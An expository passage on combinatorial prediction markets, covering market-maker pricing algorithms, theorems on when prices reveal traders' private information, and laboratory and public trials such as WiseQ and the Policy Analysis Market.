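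Agrawal, Wang and Ye (2008), in *Parimutuel Betting on Permutations*, designed an auction that takes advantage of this. Traders name any set of horse-and-place pairs and receive $1 for each pair that comes true. The operator accepts the set of orders with the best worst-case profit and obtains one price for each pair, or n² prices for n horses. The calculation takes a reasonable time even for many horses. It becomes NP-hard if each bet instead pays a flat $1 when any of its pairs comes true, even with only two pairs per bet. Chen and colleagues note that matching bets of the form "A beats B" is also NP-hard, so removing the market maker doesn't always make the calculation easier. Traders also have to wait until the auction closes to learn whether the operator has accepted their orders.

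Place prices don't determine how the horses' results are linked. Suppose three horses, A, B and C, each have a one-third chance of finishing in each place. A beats B half the time if all six orders are equally likely, but two-thirds of the time if only ABC, BCA and CAB can occur, with equal chances. Agrawal and her co-authors use maximum entropy to choose among the joint distributions that fit the prices.

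Chen and her co-authors also proposed an approximate market maker that keeps such a table of n² prices. When a trader buys "A finishes first", the program raises that entry and then rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1. The operator's loss stays bounded, but the prices differ from the LMSR's. With three horses and b = $100, buying 69.3 securities on A to finish first raises the LMSR price from 0.33 to 0.50, but the table's price only to 0.44.

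### Accepting only some bets

In the American college basketball tournament, 64 teams play 63 games. *Pricing Combinatorial Markets for Tournaments* (Chen, Goel and Pennock, 2008) shows that an LMSR can quickly price a certain set of bets on it. Traders can bet that a team wins a particular game, that it wins the game if it gets that far, or that it beats a particular opponent if they meet. For each game, the program stores the probability of each winner given the winner of the next game in the bracket. Linking the games this way forms a tree, and the time to calculate probabilities on a tree grows only in proportion to its size.

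Traders in this market can't bet that Duke will advance further than North Carolina, or that at least one of the top four teams will lose in the first round. The permitted bets can also link the results of separate games when no trader intended it. Suppose A plays B in one semifinal, C plays D in the other, and the market opens with all outcomes equally likely. With b = $100, traders buy 138.6 securities on A to win the title and the same number on C. A and C now each have a 65% chance of winning their semifinals, but if A wins its semifinal, C's chance of winning the other drops to 62%. This link disappears if the market accepts only bets on which team would win a given matchup.

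*Combinatorial Prediction Markets for Event Hierarchies* (Guo and Pennock, 2009) instead restricts traders to bets on totals, such as a party's electoral votes. The operator chooses the totals in advance and arranges them in a tree. For example, the operator could group states into regions, and regions into the country. The program calculates the distribution of each region's total from its states, then the distribution of the national total from the regions, adjusting at each level for the bets placed there. Pricing becomes NP-hard if traders can choose their own groups or weights.

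For the Senate, the House and the Ohio governorship, the tree could have one total for how many chambers the party wins and another for how many of the three offices it wins. A bet that it wins two chambers is the same as the parlay on the Senate and House. Traders could express a belief that the party is more likely to win Ohio when it wins more chambers, but not that Ohio is correlated with the Senate in particular.

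### Keeping the prices in a network

A Bayesian network can represent the LMSR's prices for any set of events, as long as trading preserves the network's independencies. Pennock and Xia worked out which bets preserve them. Buying a security multiplies the probability of every state in which it pays by the same factor, and the program then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. In a decomposable network, any bet whose events are all directly connected to each other preserves the network's structure. The program has to update only the probability tables for those events and for the events that lead to them.

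In the unemployment chain, traders can safely buy a parlay on January and February, but not on January and March. Suppose the first three months are independent, each has a 50% chance of high unemployment, and b = $100. Buying 69.3 parlays on January and March should raise the parlay's price from $0.25 to $0.40 and the chance of a high March after a high January from 0.50 to 0.67. The chain can't represent a link between January and March that doesn't pass through February.

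Pennock and Xia suggested replacing such a bet with the closest one that the network can represent. In this example, the chances for January and March each rise to about 0.61, and the parlay's price ends at about $0.37. The months remain independent, so the approximation loses the link between them that a parlay buyer usually cares about.

They also proved that the network must be decomposable even if traders bet only on single events. For example, suppose C happens exactly when A and B both do, and the network treats A and B as independent. Buying the security on C is then the same as buying the parlay on A and B, so it makes A and B dependent.

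The amount of computation depends on how densely the events are connected. A standard method groups them into overlapping clusters and stores a table for each cluster, with one entry for every combination of outcomes. A chain of thirty yes/no events has 29 clusters of two events, and their tables have 116 entries in total. If every event is directly linked to every other, there is one cluster, and its table has more than a billion entries.

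The program also has to track what each trader would have in every state, so that nobody can end up owing money they don't have. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Hanson and colleagues, 2012) showed that the same clusters can be used for this. Under the LMSR, a trader's gain in a state is b × ln(new price/old price), so the trader's holdings break up into cluster tables just as the prices do. To find the trader's worst state, the program runs the usual calculation but takes a minimum wherever it would normally add.

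As a result, one deposit can cover several bets that can't all lose at once, as it did for the two conditional bets on the Senate in the previous section. Sun and colleagues wrote that earlier systems listed every state and could handle only about 20 related yes/no events.

### Removing arbitrage step by step

An operator can also run a simple market maker for each security and correct contradictions as they appear. Suppose the House security is priced at $0.20 and the parlay on both chambers at $0.25 in separate LMSR books, each with b = $100. The parlay can't be worth more than the House security, so the operator's program buys 14.4 House securities from one book and sells 14.4 parlays to the other, which brings both prices to about $0.22. The operator is guaranteed a profit of at least 36 cents that would otherwise have gone to an arbitrageur.

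Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock proposed a market maker of this kind in 2012. Moshrefi and colleagues place it between the exact LMSR and a set of separate books that share no information. The market maker searches for broken constraints and makes trades to fix them one at a time, but checking every constraint would again be too hard. In 2016, Kroer, Dudík, Lahaie and Balakrishnan used integer programming for the search, because solvers often find answers quickly even though the worst cases are hard.

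Repairs of this kind pass on less information than the LMSR does. If a trader raises the House from $0.50 to $0.60 while the parlay is at $0.30, no constraint is broken, so a program that only removes arbitrage leaves the parlay at $0.30, while the exact LMSR would raise it. Traders can express a belief about any listed combination, but only by trading it directly.

### ParlayMarket: learning the links from trades

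A network's designer has to decide in advance which events to link. ParlayMarket, the 2026 design by Rana and colleagues, learns the links from trades instead. It stores one number θ for each event and one number W for each pair, so ten events need 55 numbers and fifty need 1,275. The probability of a state is proportional to

exp(the sum of θ over the events that happen + the sum of W over the pairs in which both happen).

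This is the same family of distributions that maximum entropy gives when a market lists single events and pairs. Every parlay's price comes from this one distribution. Exact prices would require summing over all the states, so for large markets the program uses belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each event's probability from those of the events linked to it.

The program treats each trade as evidence about the true probability of the parlay, and adjusts its stored numbers slightly to bring its own price closer to the trader's. Suppose both chambers start at 0.50 with no link, and a trader pushes the parlay from 0.25 to 0.40. With the step size of 0.2 that Rana and colleagues used in their simulations, both θs rise from 0 to 0.02 and W rises to 0.03. The model's probability for the parlay moves to about 0.26 and each chamber's to about 0.51. The program then enters "shadow trades",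 bookkeeping entries that adjust the prices of related parlays nobody has traded. One trade changes the model far less than it would change an exact LMSR, so the program needs many trades to learn a link.

Rana and colleagues proved that, if traders are informed and the starting point is close enough, the stored numbers approach the unique set that matches the true probabilities of every event and every pair. The numbers don't settle exactly, because each trade keeps moving them by an amount that depends on the step size. Rana and colleagues estimate that about 22 rounds cut the initial error to a tenth. In a large market, a round can't be a single trade, because ten events already have 55 numbers to learn and each trade gives information about only one price.

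The result is the best approximation that uses only pairs. In the parity example, it prices the three-way parlay at 12.5 cents, as maximum entropy does, although that parlay never pays. A trader who knows the rule can sell the parlay, but no choice of the six stored numbers gives correct prices for the single events, the pairs and the triple at once.

### What the simulations found

Rana and colleagues tested the design on four to nine events driven by random scores with a correlation of 0.3. In each round, an informed trader bet on a randomly chosen event or parlay. ParlayMarket's total loss stayed at about 0.15 per round (in the simulation's units of money) as the number of securities rose from 15 to 511.

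With nine events, separate LMSR books lost about 2.24 per round. A program that knew the true pair probabilities lost about 0.66, and one that knew the full model behind the scores lost about 0.93. ParlayMarket beat both programs, partly because the scores changed during each simulation and it could learn about the changes from the trades of people who saw them. The two programs couldn't learn from trades, so ParlayMarket's advantage over them doesn't show that it had better estimates of how the events were linked.

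The ranking reversed when traders could bet only on single events. ParlayMarket's loss reached about 0.18, while the other three designs lost between 0.02 and 0.06. Nine single-event prices don't contain enough information to set 36 pair numbers, so the program mispriced the parlays.

A test of ParlayMarket replayed the parlays that people had bought on Kalshi for six professional basketball games on March 7, 2026. The dealers who took the other side of the 5,436 trades made about $244,000. When ParlayMarket could turn down trades, it accepted 3,973 of them and made about $114,000, with steadier returns for the risk it took. When it had to accept every trade, it made about $159,000, but its returns were no steadier than the dealers'. The replay covers only one day, and it measures a dealer's profit, which can come from customers overpaying as well as from accurate forecasts.

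### A book for each combination

Moshrefi and colleagues introduced the low-order parlay market maker (LOPMM) in 2026, basing its design on the parlays people actually trade. The week of Kalshi data from September 2026 includes 11.4 million parlay trades. Half involved five events or fewer, and 95% involved 20 or fewer. LOPMM therefore keeps a separate LMSR book for each group of events that people trade, and each book also uses the numbers stored for the smaller groups inside it.

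Suppose all books open with equal probabilities and b = $100, and a trader believes 0.45 for "both chambers", 0.15 for "Senate only", 0.05 for "House only" and 0.35 for "neither". The program first moves the Senate book to 0.60 and leaves the House at 0.50. The book for the pair then quotes the parlay at 0.30 before anyone trades in it, so the trader pays only to move it from 0.30 to 0.45. If the trader is right, the operator loses $22.52 on average, the same as under the exact LMSR. With separate books, the operator would lose $24.53, because it would pay for the same information about the Senate twice. This extra loss grows as more books overlap.

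Now suppose a second trader raises the Senate from 0.60 to 0.70. The three designs then quote these prices:

| Security | Separate books | LOPMM | Exact LMSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| House | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Senate and House | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Senate and Ohio | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| All three | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

LOPMM passes information from small groups to larger ones but not back down. The pair's book now implies a 56% chance of winning the House, but the price in the House book is still 50%, so a trader can buy the House there and bet against it in the pair's book for a guaranteed profit of about $1.55. Moshrefi and colleagues acknowledge that traders might repeatedly extract money through cycles of trades, and their guarantees assume that traders honestly report what they know. Under that assumption, they proved that the operator's average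 loss grows only in proportion to the number of events if each event is closely linked to only a few others.

In a replay of 83 basketball games, with b = $10, separate parlay books lost $174,050 more than a market in single events alone would have, while LOPMM gained $31. The replay took every recorded trade as given, so traders could not react to LOPMM's prices or look for such cycles. In a separate simulation, traders received about 2% less per dollar from LOPMM than from separate books, and about 6% less on six-event parlays.

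The time needed to compute a quote depends on the number of events in the parlay, not on how many the exchange lists. A parlay on m events takes up to about 4^m steps, which is 16 for two events, a million for ten and a trillion for twenty. The replay left out parlays on more than eight events, which were 0.6% of its trades. In the September data, which covered every category on Kalshi, almost 30% of trades involved more than eight events.

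### Must the loss grow quadratically?

Rana and colleagues say that ParlayMarket's loss grows at most with the square of the number of events, and that no market maker can do better in the worst case. Their argument supposes that every pair of events is linked, either positively or negatively. Until the program learns which, it must misprice that pair's parlay, and an informed trader can take an amount of money proportional to b. They add up these losses over all M(M − 1)/2 pairs of M events.

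Hanson's exact LMSR is a counterexample to the claim. It accepts every parlay and can lose at most b × M × ln 2 on M events. The comparison is fair if the exact LMSR and the separate books use the same b, because buying a parlay then moves its price by the same amount in either. With b = $100 and 29 events, losing $5 on each of the 406 pairs would total $2,030, but the exact LMSR can't lose more than $2,010. For any fixed loss per pair, the quadratic total exceeds the linear limit once there are enough events.

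The mistake is to add the losses as if each pair carried separate information. If A and B always happen together, and so do B and C, then so must A and C. Once traders have corrected the first two parlays in an exact LMSR, the third is already priced correctly, and nobody can profit from it. The quadratic sum applies to a program that pays for each pair separately. It can also apply when the links are very weak, because the total then stays below Hanson's limit. Moshrefi and colleagues, who include three of ParlayMarket's four designers, give the linear limit for the exact LMSR in their comparison.

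ParlayMarket's upper limit on losses also depends on strong assumptions. The proof assumes that links are weak and that the learning error stays small however many events there are. It also assumes that every parlay's price is correct once the stored numbers reach their target, which is false in cases like the parity example. Even under these assumptions, the limit includes a small loss on every later trade, so it grows with the number of trades, unlike the exact LMSR's limit.

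The exact LMSR has the lower, linear limit but can't be computed for fifty heavily linked events. A decomposable network keeps the linear limit and is fast when its clusters are small, but it has to reject or approximate many parlays. The quadratic claim might still hold for programs that are fast and price every parlay, but Rana and colleagues' argument can't settle this because it doesn't take computing time into account.

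## Do prices reveal everything the traders know?

Even when a program quotes every price quickly, the prices can leave out something the traders know. Chen and colleagues give an example, adapted from Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in which two people bet on a presidential candidate. A voter at the Iowa caucus, an early contest for the party's nomination, knows whether the candidate will win there. An analyst in Washington doesn't know that, but knows whether the candidate needs a win or a loss in Iowa to become president.

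| Iowa | Presidency | The caucus-goer knows | The analyst knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | Wins | Wins Iowa | The two results match |
| Wins | Loses | Wins Iowa | The two results differ |
| Loses | Wins | Loses Iowa | The two results differ |
| Loses | Loses | Loses Iowa | The two results match |

Each state has a 25% chance before anyone learns anything, and the exchange lists one security, which pays $1 if the candidate becomes president. A caucus-goer who expects a win in Iowa still faces two equally likely states, and the candidate becomes president in only one of them, so the caucus-goer values the security at $0.50. The value would be the same if the caucus-goer expected a loss. The analyst also values the security at $0.50, whatever the analyst learns. Neither trades, and neither can infer anything from the other's silence, so the price stays at $0.50 even though together they know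 whether the candidate will become president. This is the parity example again, since an even number of the events "wins Iowa", "becomes president" and "the two results differ" always happens.

Adding a second security, on Iowa, lets prices reveal the information. Suppose each security has its own LMSR market maker with b = $100, and both open at $0.50. A caucus-goer who knows the candidate will win Iowa buys that security until it costs nearly $1, for a profit of about $69. The analyst sees the new price, works out who will be president, and also makes about $69 by trading the other security.

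### When agreement means the price is right

The example depends on a property called separability. Suppose the traders share a prior, which is their joint distribution before they learn anything privately. Suppose also that in every state the prior allows, every trader's private information leads them to value the securities at the same prices. The securities are separable if, for every such prior, those are the prices the traders would reach by sharing everything they know. A single prior under which they agree on a wrong price makes the securities non-separable.

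The presidency security fails this test at a price of $0.50. The pair of securities passes because the caucus-goer always values the Iowa security at exactly $0 or $1. Everyone can agree on its price only if everyone knows the Iowa result, in which case the analyst also knows who wins the presidency. Separability therefore depends on the whole set of securities and on what each trader knows. Chen and colleagues construct two securities that are each non-separable alone but separable together.

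In a market scoring rule, traders who look only one step ahead take turns moving the prices to their current estimates. The prices reach the value based on all the traders' pooled information after finitely many turns, for every prior, if and only if the securities are separable.

Under some priors, the price of a non-separable security still reveals everything the traders know. Suppose the candidate has a 60% chance of winning Iowa, and there is an independent 60% chance that the Iowa and presidential results match. The presidency security should then open at $0.52. An analyst who learns that the results match values it at $0.60, and one who learns that they differ values it at $0.40. The analyst's trade reveals whether the results match, and the caucus-goer can then move the price to $0 or $1. But if both chances were 51%, the analyst would value the security at either $0.51 or $0.49. That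 two-cent difference is easy to miss on an exchange where buying and selling prices are typically about five cents apart, as they were in Rana and colleagues' sample of single events on Kalshi.

### Traders who think ahead

A trader who expects to trade again may gain by misleading the others. Suppose the two securities are again at $0.50, and the caucus-goer knows that the candidate will win Iowa but pushes the Iowa price down to $0.20. That trade loses about $92. An analyst who believes the price, and knows that the two results match, lowers the presidency security to $0.20 as well. The caucus-goer learns from this that the results match and buys both securities up to nearly $1, earning about $161 on each. In total, the caucus-goer makes $230, compared with $69 from trading honestly, and the analyst loses $92.

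A careful analyst would not take the Iowa price at face value, so it's not obvious that prices ever come to reflect everything the traders know. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that they do if the security is separable. As trading approaches its deadline, the price converges to the security's value given all the traders' pooled information. This holds for any prior and in any equilibrium, meaning any situation in which each trader's strategy is the best reply to the others'. If the security is non-separable, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price doesn't converge to that value.

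Ostrovsky proved this both for market scoring rules and for Kyle's 1985 model, in which dealers set prices after seeing total orders, including those from people who trade for reasons unrelated to information. Chen and colleagues extended the scoring-rule result to sets of securities.

The proof imagines an outsider who shares the traders' prior and watches every trade. The outsider's probabilities change with each trade, but the expected change is always zero and the probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so by the martingale convergence theorem they eventually settle. Suppose they settle while the outsider still thinks the security could have two different values. Separability means that at least one trader then has information that would change the estimate. That trader could expect at least some fixed profit from a single trade, however late it is. In an equilibrium nobody keeps passing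 up such a profit, so the outsider must end up knowing the value.

The theorem doesn't specify when the price will be right. Ostrovsky also left open whether an equilibrium always exists in a scoring-rule market where traders value late profits as much as early ones. He did prove that one exists in a version of Kyle's model with a limited set of order sizes.

How long traders wait to trade depends on how their information is related. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, show that under the logarithmic rule, a trader who honestly reveals information earns on average b times the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome. Suppose two pollsters each have a poll that picks the winner 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the price opens at $0.50 and b = $100, the first to trade earns $19.27 on average and the second earns only $12.65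 because the polls partly repeat each other, so both want to trade quickly.

In the caucus example with 60% chances and only the presidency security, the incentive is reversed, and each trader would rather wait. Whoever trades first earns $1.93 on average, and the other then earns $67.30 by combining the two pieces of information. Ostrovsky reports a related result by Dimitrov and Sami. When signals are independent, a market scoring rule without discounting has no equilibrium that is certain to reveal all the traders' information within a finite number of trades.

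Kong and Schoenebeck also show that agreement can be trusted if the traders' signals are independent once the outcome is given, as the polls are. The traders' combined unrevealed information is then worth at most the sum of what each could expect to earn by revealing their own. If none of ten traders could expect to make more than $1 this way, the market is missing at most $10 worth of information. This limit doesn't hold in the original caucus example, where each trader's secret is worth nothing alone but the two together are worth $69.

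### Payoffs that honest traders can work out

Some years before Ostrovsky's theorem, *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) studied traders who always bid honestly. Each trader knows the answer to one yes/no question, and a security pays $1 or nothing depending on all the answers. In every round, each trader offers one unit of the security for sale and bids their estimate of its value, and the price is the average bid.

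Suppose the security pays $1 if either of two traders' answers is yes, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. A trader whose answer is no bids $0.50, and a trader whose answer is yes bids $1. If one trader has each answer, the price is the average bid, $0.75. The trader who bid $0.50 can tell from this price that the other bid $1, so both bid $1 in the next round.

Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that the price reaches the true value under every prior exactly when the payoff is a weighted threshold function. In such a function, each yes answer adds a fixed number of points, which may be negative, and the security pays if the total reaches a target. A parlay qualifies because it pays if the number of yes answers equals the number of events. A security on a candidate winning the US Electoral College also qualifies, because each state the candidate carries adds its electoral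 votes and the target is 270 (ignoring the two states that can split their votes). If each of 51 traders knew the result in one state or the District of Columbia, the price of that single security would reveal whether the candidate had won.

The caucus example is not a threshold function. The four states can be plotted as the corners of a square, with Iowa on one axis and the analyst's answer on the other. The two states in which the candidate becomes president are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

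With n traders, convergence takes at most n rounds, because each new price gives everyone one more linear equation in the unknown answers. For some threshold functions it takes at least n/2 rounds. The model assumes that people trade in every round, even though rational, risk-neutral people have no reason to bet against each other without a subsidy.

Ostrovsky identified other securities that are always separable, including state securities and those whose payment is a sum of amounts, each determined by one trader's information. If all the traders agree that a state security is worth more than zero, none of them has ruled out that state, and pooling their information would tell them nothing new.

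### How many securities a guarantee takes

An operator who wants a forecast needs more than correct prices. Suppose the exchange replaces both securities in the caucus example with one parlay that pays $1 if the candidate wins Iowa and the presidency. This is a state security, so it is separable. If the candidate loses Iowa, the parlay's price correctly falls to zero, but the operator learns nothing about who will be president. The correct price of the presidency security would give the operator that forecast, but the traders may never reach that price.

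Chen and colleagues call a set of securities informative about an event if the set is separable and its prices determine the event's probability. They ask which securities a designer needs to list to guarantee this.

A designer who wants the probability of every event and knows nothing about who knows what needs a complete market. By the rank condition, incomplete prices can leave some probabilities undetermined. In a complete market, traders who agree on all the prices also agree on the probability of every state, so completeness guarantees separability too. The caucus-goer, for example, gives zero probability to two of the four states, so the analyst can agree on all the prices only if the analyst has also ruled out those two states.

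Even one event's probability can require many securities to forecast. Suppose the event happens in some states and not in others, and the smaller of these two groups has n states. A guaranteed forecast then needs at least n − 1 independent securities. Ten yes/no events give 1,024 states, and each event happens in 512 of them, so forecasting one event takes at least 511 securities, compared with 1,023 for the full joint distribution.

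The proof builds a caucus example inside the market. With fewer than 511 securities, two different distributions over the "yes" states must give the same prices, and so must two over the "no" states. The proof labels these yes-1, yes-2, no-1 and no-2, and assumes each is equally likely to be the true one. One trader learns whether the true distribution is numbered 1 or 2. The other learns whether it is in the pair yes-1 and no-2 or the pair yes-2 and no-1. Together they know whether the event happens, but whatever each trader learns, each values every security at the average of its "yes" and "no" prices.

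These guarantees have to hold for every conceivable division of knowledge, including very contrived ones. If the designer knows the actual division, and the traders' pooled knowledge identifies the state, Chen and colleagues show that one security is enough. For the caucus example, it could pay $1 if the two results differ plus $2 if the candidate loses Iowa:

| State | Payment |
|---|---|
| Wins Iowa and the presidency | $0 |
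| Wins Iowa only | $1 |
| Loses both | $2 |
| Wins the presidency only | $3 |

With all states equally likely, the security opens at $1.50. The analyst would move the price to $1 or $2, the caucus-goer would move it again, and the final price would identify the state. But a payment of $3 for losing Iowa and winning the presidency is an odd thing to bet on, and the design works only if the designer is right about what the traders know. Suppose the market instead has one insider, who knows only who will be president. The security pays $0 or $3 if the candidate wins and $1 or $2 if the candidate loses, so the insider values it at $1.50 either way and never trades.

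A designer could instead look for the smallest informative set from a list of ordinary bets. Chen and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard even if every bet pays $1 or nothing and a single trader knows everything. For example, suppose the trader knows which of a company's hundred products, if any, the company will recall. The exchange can list bets such as "it recalls a toy" or "it recalls something made in Ohio". To find out whether there will be any recall, the exchange needs bets that together cover all hundred products. Finding the fewest such bets is the set cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem that their proof uses.

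The theorems are consistent with the good record of prediction markets, because a market can forecast well without revealing everything its traders know. Chen and colleagues expect that real markets miss some of this knowledge, and that better-chosen securities would reveal more. They also point out that traders can explain their reasoning outside the prices, for instance in an exchange's comment section. The analyst could post what Iowa means, although doing so before trading would give the profit away.

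### What happens when the assumptions fail

Ostrovsky's theorem assumes that the traders start from a common prior, care only about average profit, can keep trading, and play an equilibrium. If they start with different opinions, a rising price may reflect a trader's information or only a trader's optimism. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) considers a different condition, in which what traders learn can be verified. If the verifiable information leaves only one possible value for the security, the price reaches that value, even for non-separable securities.

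Risk-averse traders may buy a security as insurance, which makes their trades harder to interpret. *Information Aggregation and Allocative Efficiency in Smooth Markets* (Iyer, Johari and Moallemi, 2014) shows that an observer who knows the prior and sees every trade can still recover the traders' pooled probabilities under four conditions. The market must be complete for the outcomes that affect traders' payments, the traders' holdings must settle down, their signals must be independent given the outcome, and in the long run a tiny purchase and a tiny sale must have the same price per security. The prices are risk-neutral probabilities, so they may differ from the pooled ones unless at least one trader is risk-neutral.

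The caucus example violates the condition that signals be independent given the outcome. If the candidate becomes president, a win in Iowa always goes with matching results, so the two traders' signals are not independent. Adding Iowa to the list of outcomes makes them independent, but then the market is no longer complete with only a presidency security.

Market makers that use a cost function, such as the LMSR, can satisfy the price condition, but exchanges with a persistent gap between buying and selling prices do not. In Rana and colleagues' sample, combos on Kalshi had an average gap of almost 12 cents. With that gap, a trader who thinks a combo is worth four cents more than the midpoint would expect to lose about two cents by buying it, so their information stays private.

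Some traders can't settle on a single probability. Suppose a trader thinks an event's chance is between 40% and 60% and judges every trade by the worst case in that range. This trader won't buy above $0.40 or sell below $0.60, so a market that opens at $0.45 or $0.55 stays there. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) prove that such caution, called ambiguity aversion, can stop even separable securities from revealing what traders know, and that the operator's choice of opening price can affect how much information prices reveal. Their experiments confirmed both effects. They define a stricter class of "strongly separable" securities that avoids the problem.

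A trader with little money moves the price less, but the trade can still reveal what the trader knows. With b = $100, a caucus-goer who has only $10 can raise the Iowa security from $0.50 to about $0.55. An analyst who knows that this buyer has inside knowledge can learn enough from that small rise to push both prices the rest of the way. If trading is anonymous, the analyst can't tell whether the rise came from inside knowledge or a supporter's hunch.

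The theorems also assume that traders draw every possible conclusion from every price. If some traders don't, prices can fail to reveal what the traders know. Suppose the caucus-goer's trades reveal the Iowa result, but the analyst ignores the Iowa price. The presidency security then stays at $0.50, even though the Iowa price and the analyst's knowledge together identify the winner. Nobody else can work out the winner, because the analyst's knowledge never affects a price.

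Prices can reveal more of what traders know if traders can buy information. In the original example, the analyst's secret is worth $69 to the caucus-goer, who would pay $20 for a report that revealed it. That would end the false agreement at $0.50. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) sorts securities by their payments alone into those that always reveal the traders' information, those that do so once information is cheap enough, and those that may fail however cheap it gets. An operator can use this classification without knowing who knows what, whereas the single-security design requires that knowledge.

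A study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, cited in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), found that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

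## How did experimental and public combinatorial markets perform?

If prices can fail to reflect more than half of traders' private information, prices in a market that quotes every combination might reflect even less of it, because the same few people have many more prices to correct. Researchers have tested such markets in a laboratory and in three public trials between 2011 and 2015. Every design could express a full joint forecast, but people bet on only a small part of it, and the designers supplied much of what the prices implied about how events were related.

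### Three people, seven numbers

Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida (2009), in *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets*, gave the members of each group different information about a set of yes/no variables, only a few of which were related to each other. One setting had three subjects and three variables, so a full forecast took seven numbers, about two per person. The other had six subjects and eight variables, which have 256 possible states, so a full forecast took 255 numbers, more than 40 per person.

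Some groups traded in simple markets, one for each variable. Others used a combinatorial call market, which collects orders on any combination and then matches them all at once, or Hanson's combinatorial market maker. The researchers also had people forecast alone, rewarded by a scoring rule, and tried two ways of merging their reports into a group forecast. A scoring rule also rewards traders who use the market maker, so comparing them with the people who forecast alone shows how much people gain from seeing and correcting each other's forecasts.

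Ledyard's chapter in *Information Markets*, edited by Hahn and Tetlock (2006), measures experiments of the same two sizes by Kullback–Leibler distance, where a smaller distance means a better forecast. Simple markets do badly on this measure even if all their prices are right. Suppose the correct forecast for Congress is the earlier one, with 0.45 for "both chambers", 0.15 for "Senate only", 0.05 for "House only" and 0.35 for "neither". An uninformed forecast that gives each state 0.25 is at a distance of 0.225. If simple markets correctly price the Senate at 0.60 and the House at 0.50, and the two are treated as independent, the resulting forecast is at 0.205, which is less than a tenth closer. The handicap is smaller when few variables are related, as in this experiment.

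*The Policy Analysis Market*, a 2003 paper by Polk and colleagues including all three experimenters, reports tests on groups of students at the California Institute of Technology. The call market and the market maker both outperformed the simple markets. The paper doesn't give the margin or show whether the ranking held for both small and large problems, so it is hard to judge how much the extra bets helped. Hanson later wrote in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that such markets are easy to build for up to millions of numbers and that laboratory experiments had confirmed their accuracy, though his experiment with Ledyard and Ishikida stopped at 255 numbers.

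The laboratory tests were done for a market on economic, civil and military conditions in the Middle East, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was paying for. Its builders chose Hanson's market maker because of how it did in the tests. They expected each trader to understand only a few of the issues. An expert on Jordan, for instance, could have bet on whether the monarchy would stay stable if Iraqi resistance to US forces lasted a long time, without having a view on how long it would last. The system had room for 10,000 traders, who would have deposited their own money. The market was due to open in September 2003. In July, as Hahn and Tetlock recount, the *New York Post* reported that the Pentagon was planning a market in terrorist attacks. The outcry ended the project before anyone had traded.

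### An election game with millions of possible bets

The public trials that took place used points instead of deposits. In *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues describe WiseQ, a free game they ran at Microsoft from September 16, 2012 until election day on November 6. Each player got 1,400 points and could make 23 kinds of prediction, covering the presidential, Senate and governors' races, combinations of these, a candidate's electoral vote total, and the monthly jobs figures. Players could even bet that one party would win an unbroken path of neighbouring states from Canada to Mexico.

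The prices came from the arbitrage-removing market maker that Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock had proposed earlier that year. By the end it was running 2,840 separate LMSR books.

Of the 680 people who signed up, 437 made a total of 3,137 trades. The median trader made four purchases, and more than three-quarters never sold anything. Combinations on the presidential race drew 150 buyers, who bought about three each, and combinations that mixed presidential, Senate and governors' races drew 12. The two kinds together made up roughly 490 purchases, or about one in six.

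Players spent the most points (1,900) on a Democratic win in both Virginia and Wisconsin. They spent the second most on Democratic wins in all five of Colorado, Iowa, New Hampshire, Ohio and Virginia. Some bets combined wins for both parties, such as a Republican win in Florida and a Democratic win in the presidential race. Ten of the twelve most popular combinations involved Florida, Ohio or Virginia, the three states where the campaigns spent most on advertising. Players spent about 14,000 points on all twelve, compared with about 166,000 on the twelve most popular single questions.

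Players bought 514 different bets, and 261 of them had only one buyer. On an exchange that matches customers with each other, the buyers of most of those 261 bets would probably have found nobody to trade with.

The points were worthless outside the game, so players might have staked everything on long shots to try to top the leaderboard. Many would then have lost everything, and many others would have won hugely. Dudík and colleagues checked for this and found that many players did lose everything, but they did not find many huge wins. The median player made a small profit. Since the LMSR rewards traders for raising the probability of what actually happens, this means most players improved the forecast slightly. The average daily profit fell to about zero by October 10, which suggests that players had made most of the easy corrections within a month.

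### How good were the forecasts, and whose were they?

Dudík and colleagues compared WiseQ every four hours with a statistical model based on the economy, incumbency and past results, and with PredictWise, which combined that model with polls and real-money market prices. By average logarithmic score, WiseQ was ahead for most of the period on the 51 presidential contests (the states and the District of Columbia) and slightly behind on 33 Senate races. These 84 races amount to fewer than 84 independent tests, because a single national swing moves many of them together.

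WiseQ's lead was larger for pairs of states. The 51 contests form 1,275 pairs with four possible outcomes each, or 5,100 probabilities. PredictWise gave no joint forecasts, so the researchers derived them using two rules. The first treats the states as independent. The second assumes that Obama wins a state only if he also wins every state where his chances were better, as in the linked distribution for the Senate and House. The second rule beat the first throughout, and WiseQ did better than both.

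It would be easy to credit the traders with this, but WiseQ hadn't started from independence. For each pair, the designers set the opening probability that the Republicans won both states to

(1 − ρ) × P(A) × P(B) + ρ × (the smaller of P(A) and P(B)).

The number ρ is the designers' guess about how closely the states move together. With prices of 0.60 and 0.50, ρ = 0 gives a joint price of 0.30, ρ = 0.5 gives 0.40, and ρ = 1 gives 0.50. Even without trading, a fixed rule like this may beat both of the simple rules that the researchers applied to PredictWise. Dudík and colleagues found that the opening prices for the presidential questions were very accurate, and that trading could not have improved them dramatically under any setting of b.

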